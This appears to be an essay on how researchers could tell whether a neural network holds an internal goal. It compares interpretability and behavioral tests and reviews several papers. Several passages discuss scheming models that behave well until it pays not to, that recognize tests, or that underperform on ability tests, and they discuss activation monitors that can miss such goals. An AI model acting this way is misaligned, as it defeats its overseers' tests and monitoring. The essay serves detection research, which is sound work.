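The minimum score is better at excluding things that resemble goals but aren't. A trait can do well on every criterion except content, as network A does, and a belief can do well on every criterion except use as a standard. High scores on the other criteria shouldn't make up for the one failure that shows something isn't a goal.

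But a single test that reads too low can also lower the minimum. If a network's true score is 0.6 on all four criteria, and each test is independently equally likely to come out 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the minimum will be 0.5 fifteen times out of sixteen. Both methods also assume that a score of 0.6 means the same thing on each scale, which nobody has established. Researchers should publish all four scores, however they combine them.

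### Which criteria are necessary

Of the criteria, the one with the strongest case for being necessary is that the system uses the goal to select actions, because an internal objective is by definition a criterion for selecting actions. This excludes the goal of a fictional thief, which can shape a whole novel without being the goal of the model that writes it. It is enough that the system would use the goal if it had the chance. People have goals they never act on, such as seeing Antarctica one day, but such a goal would influence their choices if someone offered them a cheap ticket. A test therefore has to give the system a chance to use the goal.

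Sensitivity to content seems necessary too, though in a weaker form than the goal-swap test. Without it, nothing separates a goal from a trait or a habit. The best objection is that a goal might be so deeply built in that nobody can swap it, just as a person can't decide to stop wanting food. Requiring that researchers can make the swap by editing activations would be too strict, because they might have to edit the weights.

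If any edit counts, however, even the lookup table passes, because someone could rewrite every entry. The edit should be much simpler than a list of the new behaviors it produces, and it should leave the system's skills intact. This rules out rewriting thousands of moves but allows changing the search program's preference about three in a row. The bond-trading network is a borderline case, because changing 40 rules might alter thousands of trades.

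A simple edit could follow a short rule that changes every weight slightly, so it doesn't have to be local. Localization therefore looks like evidence of a goal rather than a necessary condition. Without that condition, "goal" might be only a summary of behavior, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* does call for a relatively compact goal. But the robot that stores three copies of its goal for safety still has that goal. Finding a small state that redirects many behaviors is still excellent evidence, provided researchers have ruled out a dormant pathway.

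Invariance is also mostly evidence of a goal rather than a requirement. A taxi driver can have the goal of reaching the station even though the next passenger will want to go somewhere else. Some persistence is necessary, because a target that changed at every step could not guide a ten-step plan. How much more persistence a goal needs depends on what people want to use it for. For example, a goal that changes with every change in the surroundings is useless for prediction.

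These conclusions apply only to the meaning of "goal" that matters here. Abel and Ho say goals have two key properties, that they control rational behavior and that they can be combined, but they don't offer these as necessary and sufficient conditions either.

### Which criteria matter for which purpose

For predicting a system's behavior in new situations, invariance and content matter most, and localization matters much less. The rule based on three distances predicts whether the maze network's mouse will go for the cheese better than a list of the eleven channels does. "It plays to win" predicts the results of even a perfect lookup table's games, but only as long as the rules stay the same.

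Editing a goal requires localized control and sensitivity to content. It doesn't require finding the original goal, since an edit can work even where tracing reveals little. But the editor needs to know about redundant copies, because they could restore the old goal if the edit weakened. Installing a new goal may be easier than deleting the old one, just as adding a language direction changed a model's output while removing it left some of the information behind.

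Messy goals make editing harder still, because changing a goal may also change a system's abilities. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to help them, while Fred loves the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, because his compassion distracts him and makes him gentler with the animals. Giving a network a new goal might similarly weaken some of its old skills.

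The most important criteria for judging whether a system could scheme are how it uses its goal and how long the goal lasts. Carlsmith argues that a schemer's good behavior must depend on its calculation that behaving well will bring it power later, and that it must be ready to stop when the calculation changes. Fixed habits of good behavior can't adjust in this way. He therefore sees some reason to think that scheming requires a cleaner kind of goal than ordinary helpfulness does. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts its play to win, but it would have to be much more goal-directed to scheme.

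However, a model can scheme without storing its goal in one distinct place. Carlsmith points out that people are fairly messy and still seek power, so failing to find a localized goal should not be reassuring. Missing a schemer would also be much worse than investigating a harmless model. It therefore makes sense to investigate any model that passes two of the four tests, even though this would include 18 percent of the models without a goal in the earlier example. Some of those false alarms would be useful, because a network with a malicious trait may deserve attention even if it has no goal.

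Researchers should also be careful about dismissing a goal because it lasts only one prompt. An agent working on a long project may write notes and read them later. If the notes include the goal, each new prompt restores it, so the agent can pursue it for weeks even though no activation lasts that long. A test for persistence would have to cover the notes as well as the network.

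## Whether looking inside can settle the question

An agent that reads its goal from a file of notes keeps part of that goal outside its network. Some philosophers think goals in general are partly outside the agent, and doubt that inspecting a network could ever show what it is trying to achieve. Others want researchers to study behavior first, or think having a goal just means behaving in a certain way.

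### The case against an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model that researchers chose to describe it. One of their reasons is multiple realizability, meaning that very different mechanisms can produce the same state. Two networks could both seek cheese but work in unrelated ways, so a pattern of activity that indicates a cheese goal in one might not indicate one in the other.

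This is a serious problem for a probe that researchers train on some networks and apply to others. It matters less for tests that edit a network and watch what it does. Researchers can check whether a state redirects a network even if it doesn't look like the corresponding state in another network, just as a doctor can check whether an artificial heart pumps blood even though it contains no muscle. But they have to find the state again in each network, and there can be more than one explanation of how even a very simple network works.

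Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal's content lies outside the agent, a view called externalism. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They think the mouse can still be directed toward cheese, just as an astronaut who thinks she is flying to the Evening Star is really flying to Venus.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses the best-known argument for externalism, by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagines a planet where a substance called XYZ looks and behaves like water but isn't H₂O. People there mean XYZ when they say "water", even if their brains work exactly like ours. Chalmers suggests that researchers could include facts about a network's surroundings when interpreting it, or settle for narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal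 states. For example, "the clear liquid around here" usually explains a person's behavior about as well as "water" does.

Narrow content is often better for predicting what a system will do. A mouse that looks for something yellow will go to a yellow block, which we wouldn't expect if we described its goal as cheese. But narrow content may not tell us the consequences of what the system does. If an agent's goal is to delete the file at a certain address, we have to look outside the network to learn whether that file is a rough draft or the only backup.

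Their third argument is that people can describe a goal at any level of detail. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or any piece? Does it want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later? Would legal ownership satisfy it? However many statements describe a goal, one can always add another and ask whether the agent wants that too. Rajcic and Søgaard think such questions are very hard to settle without precise definitions of the goals, which are impractical outside toy examples.

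Researchers could test many of these questions by experiment. They can replace the cheese and see whether the mouse chases the new piece. They can watch whether a tennis player takes unnecessary risks when she is far ahead, to find out whether she wants to win or to win by a wide margin. As with Fodor's frog, there will still be some descriptions that no experiment has told apart, and researchers can report all of them.

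A measurement can also depend on a choice and still be objective. The length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the bays, but two surveyors who use the same ruler should get about the same answer. Similarly, the question of whether this network has a goal may have no single answer, but a narrower question does, such as whether this state makes the network choose cheese over a yellow block in these mazes.

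Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures completely, but they want researchers to state the assumptions behind them. They would rather put many agents in a realistic simulation and observe features such as persistence, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They compare this to pilots learning to fly in simulators. They acknowledge the objection that people's use of AI keeps changing, so a simulation based on today's use may not show how agents will behave later.

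### A thousand small classifiers

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from an experiment that neural networks don't encode goals directly and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable in the weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks required a network to sort points into two groups that a straight boundary could separate, but the groups came from different distributions in each task. The researchers then used linear and nonlinear probes to identify which task each network had learned from its weights, and both kinds did no better than chance.

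The experiment is a weak test of whether networks have internal objectives. Its networks only sort points, so the supposed goal is just the training task. It also examines weights, whereas most of the methods the paper criticizes examine activations. Xu and Rivera, whose work is the paper's main example of the internal approach, report that they trained classifiers on activations.

Even for weights, the probes may have failed because many different sets of weights do exactly the same thing. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input x by w and then multiply the result by v, with one task requiring the output 6x and the other −6x.

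| w | v | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6x |
| −2 | −3 | 6x |
| 2 | −3 | −6x |
| −2 | 3 | −6x |

No linear probe on w and v can separate the first two networks from the last two, because the two networks for each task lie at opposite corners of a rectangle. But multiplying w by v shows which task each network performs, so the weights do contain this information.

A nonlinear probe could learn to multiply, but larger networks make this much harder. In a linear network with 10 hidden units, reversing the signs of the weights going into and out of any unit, or reordering the units, leaves the output unchanged. This gives 2¹⁰ × 10! ≈ 3.7 billion equivalent networks, and a probe trained on 1,000 networks sees very few of them. This could explain the result if the networks in the experiment had hidden layers. Without hidden layers, their weights would describe the boundary directly, and the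 probes' failure to tell two clearly different boundaries apart would be puzzling. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes' limitations may be responsible, but consider this less likely because both kinds of probe failed.

Other researchers have had more success with weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a language model before and after further training, and used the differences to build auditing methods that find the trained behavior from the weights. This comparison avoids the problem of reordered units because both versions of the model started from the same network. But it identifies what the further training changed, which may be a habit rather than a goal.

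Weights are harder to interpret without an earlier version of the network for comparison. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that a network may have strong connections between parts that are never active together. Researchers can therefore think such a connection plays a role that it doesn't, even when they know what each part represents.

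### Mice that track their progress

Rajcic and Søgaard also point to evidence from mice, which they think shows that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained mice to collect water from four places in a small maze, in a repeating order. Each new task moved the water to different places but kept the four-step loop. After enough tasks, the mice learned the pattern. When they had found the fourth reward in a new task, they went straight back to the first place more often than expected by chance, although they had never made that trip in that task.

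The researchers recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, and 74 percent of them tracked how far the mouse had come toward its next reward. For instance, a cell active at the halfway point would respond after one step if the reward was two steps away, and after two steps if it was four. The cells kept this role when the water moved, and neither running speed nor elapsed time nor distance could explain their activity.

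Such a cell would fail the test of sensitivity to content, because its activity is the same wherever the mouse is going. A researcher looking for goals could still easily mistake it for a goal representation, since it is active whenever the mouse pursues a reward and behaves the same way in every task.

However, the mice in the study may still have had a representation of their destination. Some of the progress cells also responded to particular places. Others fired a fixed fraction of a loop after the mouse had visited a certain place. One such cell fired about three quarters of a loop after a reward at location 6, regardless of where the mouse was. El-Gaby and colleagues argue that these cells together encode the whole sequence of steps to come. The cells' activity also helped predict whether the mouse would return to a given place, sometimes tens of seconds in advance, even after the researchers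 accounted for its earlier choices.

This looks a lot like a representation of where to go next, spread over many cells and organized by the structure of the task. Recordings alone can't show that it guides the mice. They also can't show whether the mice represented water as such, because every reward was water. Likewise, a network may represent a goal as a position in a sequence, and a probe that looks only for the destination's coordinates could miss it.

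### Friedman and Duede's case for behavior

Friedman and Duede think that matching internal states to lists of features for beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile, because a state may match several lists or fit a category nobody considered.

Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent but privately doubt it. Accepted claims guide behavior, are fairly consistent with one another and can concern any subject, so they could meet many of the standards for belief. But people may stop accepting a claim when the stakes rise, whereas a belief should change only with the evidence. Telling them apart therefore requires varying the stakes and the evidence separately.

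Goals need similar tests. Suppose a model tries to maximize profit in a simulated shop but gives up some profit when customers would otherwise lose their savings. An experiment with only harmless products might find an internal state that seems to represent profit, but it could not show what the model would sacrifice for profit.

Friedman and Duede compare this with a debate in neuroscience. Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. They also discussed fish that use electric fields to sense objects in the dark. Researchers had studied these fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. The researchers realized only after watching the fish hunt that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain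 that they would otherwise have missed.

For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend studying behavior in many different environments. They treat a conversation as the model's environment and suggest varying the model's training or standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. In one study they describe, Geng and colleagues asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. The researchers could measure these shifts without deciding whether the models had beliefs.

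The tests should also be severe, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test for a property is severe if a model without that property would almost certainly fail it. Suppose a model that follows simple habits has a 30 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests for a goal. It will pass all five only about 0.2 percent of the time, so passing all five is good evidence against simple habits.

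Friedman and Duede admit that behavior in one environment may not carry over to another, but they regard this as a reason to draw conclusions slowly rather than as a weakness. They also mention the problem of models that behave differently when they detect that they are being observed, but offer no solution. This is a large gap in a method for finding dangerous goals, because even a severe test for habits may miss a scheming model. If such a model has a 99 percent chance of recognizing each test, independently of the others, and behaves well whenever it does, it has a 37 percent chance of recognizing every test in a set of 100 and behaving well throughout.

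### Measuring goals from behavior

Some researchers have tried to turn behavioral attribution into a number. MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. In a simplified version of their measure, the score is the average of

log₂(q / (1/k))

where q is the probability that the assumption gave to the action the system took, and k is the number of actions available. The assumption can allow for some inconsistency, and researchers choose the amount that gives the best predictions.

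Suppose a mouse passes many junctions with two exits each. If it always takes the exit toward the cheese, the score is 1. If it does so 80 percent of the time, the best assumption gives that exit a probability of 0.8, and the score is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28

If it chooses at random, the score is 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure can give odd results. In a maze without cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse that wants cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders about. The measure gives both mice 0, which seems right if 0 is read as "no evidence from this maze" rather than "no goal". The natural remedy is to test the mice in a maze that contains cheese.

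The example of two mice raises a more serious problem. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Its best move depends on what the other mouse is thinking, which may depend on what the first mouse is thinking. Methods exist for such cases, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Researchers therefore have to make simplifying assumptions, and a score based on wrong assumptions may predict behavior badly. This matters for AI agents that work with people and with each other.

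A low score may also mean that a system lacks ability rather than a goal. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed correcting for this by estimating a system's abilities in controlled tests, working out how well it could do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and comparing that with its actual performance. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe this method.

Suppose a mouse picks the correct exit 90 percent of the time in tests of single junctions. In mazes with 10 such junctions and no chance to turn back, it should reach the cheese about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If it succeeds in 33 percent of the mazes, it is using nearly all of its ability. If it succeeds in 10 percent, something other than ability is holding it back, perhaps a weak interest in cheese. If researchers looked only at its success rate in the mazes, the mouse would seem unreliable in both cases.

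The correction assumes that the system tried its best in the ability tests. If a model deliberately performed badly on them, it would seem less capable than it is, and its poor performance on the larger task would look like full effort. Neither measure can distinguish goals that lead to the same actions, such as getting the cheese and going to the corner in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner.

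### Interpretationism

Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief or a goal if attributing it is the best way to explain what the system does, so for them behavior is more than evidence of a goal. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a version of this view. They start from the idea that language models resemble photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written. But a model can invent a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just made out of typed characters, and that name can't have inherited its meaning from a human author.

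*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) summarizes the view that a model has intentions if attributing them to it is the most tractable way to explain its behavior. These can include the intention to refer to a particular part of a picture. On this view, a model can also have a goal without containing any particular kind of internal state.

The classic objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible conversations. It would sound intelligent without thinking. The perfect tic-tac-toe table raises the same issue for goals, since "it wants to win" explains its moves even though the table contains no preference for winning. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally such machines, because they produce text that was not in their training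 data.

Interpretationism is a view about what the word "goal" means, so no experiment on a network's activations can refute it. But an interpretationist still needs to predict behavior in new situations, and looking inside the network can help. If a model has behaved well in every test, "it wants to help" and "it wants to look helpful until nobody is checking" explain the results equally well. Finding out whether the model keeps track of who is checking would help to choose between them.

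### What internal access adds

Looking inside can also help explain failures. Millière and Buckner describe a test for a language model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers use a probe to check whether the model's activations represent the subject as plural. If so, they change the activations to represent it as singular. If the model then writes the correct verb, its mistake probably came from representing the subject as plural.

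One could do the same with a mouse that walks away from the cheese. If the network represents the cheese in the wrong place, and correcting the location sends the mouse to it, then the mouse was pursuing the cheese all along. If the network already had the right location, the problem lies elsewhere, possibly in the goal. Arghal and colleagues did part of this when they compared GPT-OSS-20B's wrong moves with its decoded map, but they did not correct the map to see whether the moves improved.

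Internal evidence can also reveal that a model recognizes a test. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations into English and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. They confirmed their findings with other methods, which was important because the training behind these translations doesn't explicitly reward accurate descriptions. A study of behavior alone could have counted the model's good conduct in those cases as evidence of how it acts in ordinary use.

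Researchers have much better access to a network than to a brain. Friedman and Duede quote Goldstein and Levinstein as saying "we have perfect internal access to LLMs", and doubt that this access will be either necessary or sufficient for finding desires. Chalmers is more optimistic. In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis imagined having all the physical facts about a man called Karl and using them to work out what he believes and wants. Nobody has all the facts about a real person, but researchers can know almost everything about an AI system's computation and can find out what the system would do under different conditions.

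Researchers can know every number in a network without knowing what the numbers mean. Chalmers acknowledges that no complete theory leads from facts about a computation to facts about goals. Probes for goals also need labels, which will often have to come from behavior, so Friedman and Duede are right that researchers should not study activations alone. Their proposal also includes internal methods, although they expect these to be less important.

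The idea of a severe test also applies to edits. The two-by-two test is fairly severe because few mechanisms would produce the right pattern unless they combined a goal with a belief. Passing it is much stronger evidence than finding a state that matches a list of features. Running the same test in many kinds of maze would also answer much of Friedman and Duede's criticism.

### What Anthropic's tools can support

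Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team reported a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

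This does not make behavior a better guide. One of Anthropic's reasons for the change is that people may learn less from what models write as more of their reasoning happens without words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

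According to Lindsey, translating internal activity into text is proving more practical than fully explaining it, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on its models in use. But the team does not consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They can give investigators a lead, such as a sign that a model knew it was breaking a rule, which other methods can then check. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, because the monitor may have missed a harmful goal.

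Identifying a goal is harder than finding out what a model was thinking about when it broke a rule. Chalmers has proposed a "thought logging" system that would list an AI's beliefs and goals as it works, with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess". Anthropic's translations resemble parts of such a log. But to trust an entry about a goal, researchers would have to change the corresponding state and check whether the model starts pursuing something else.
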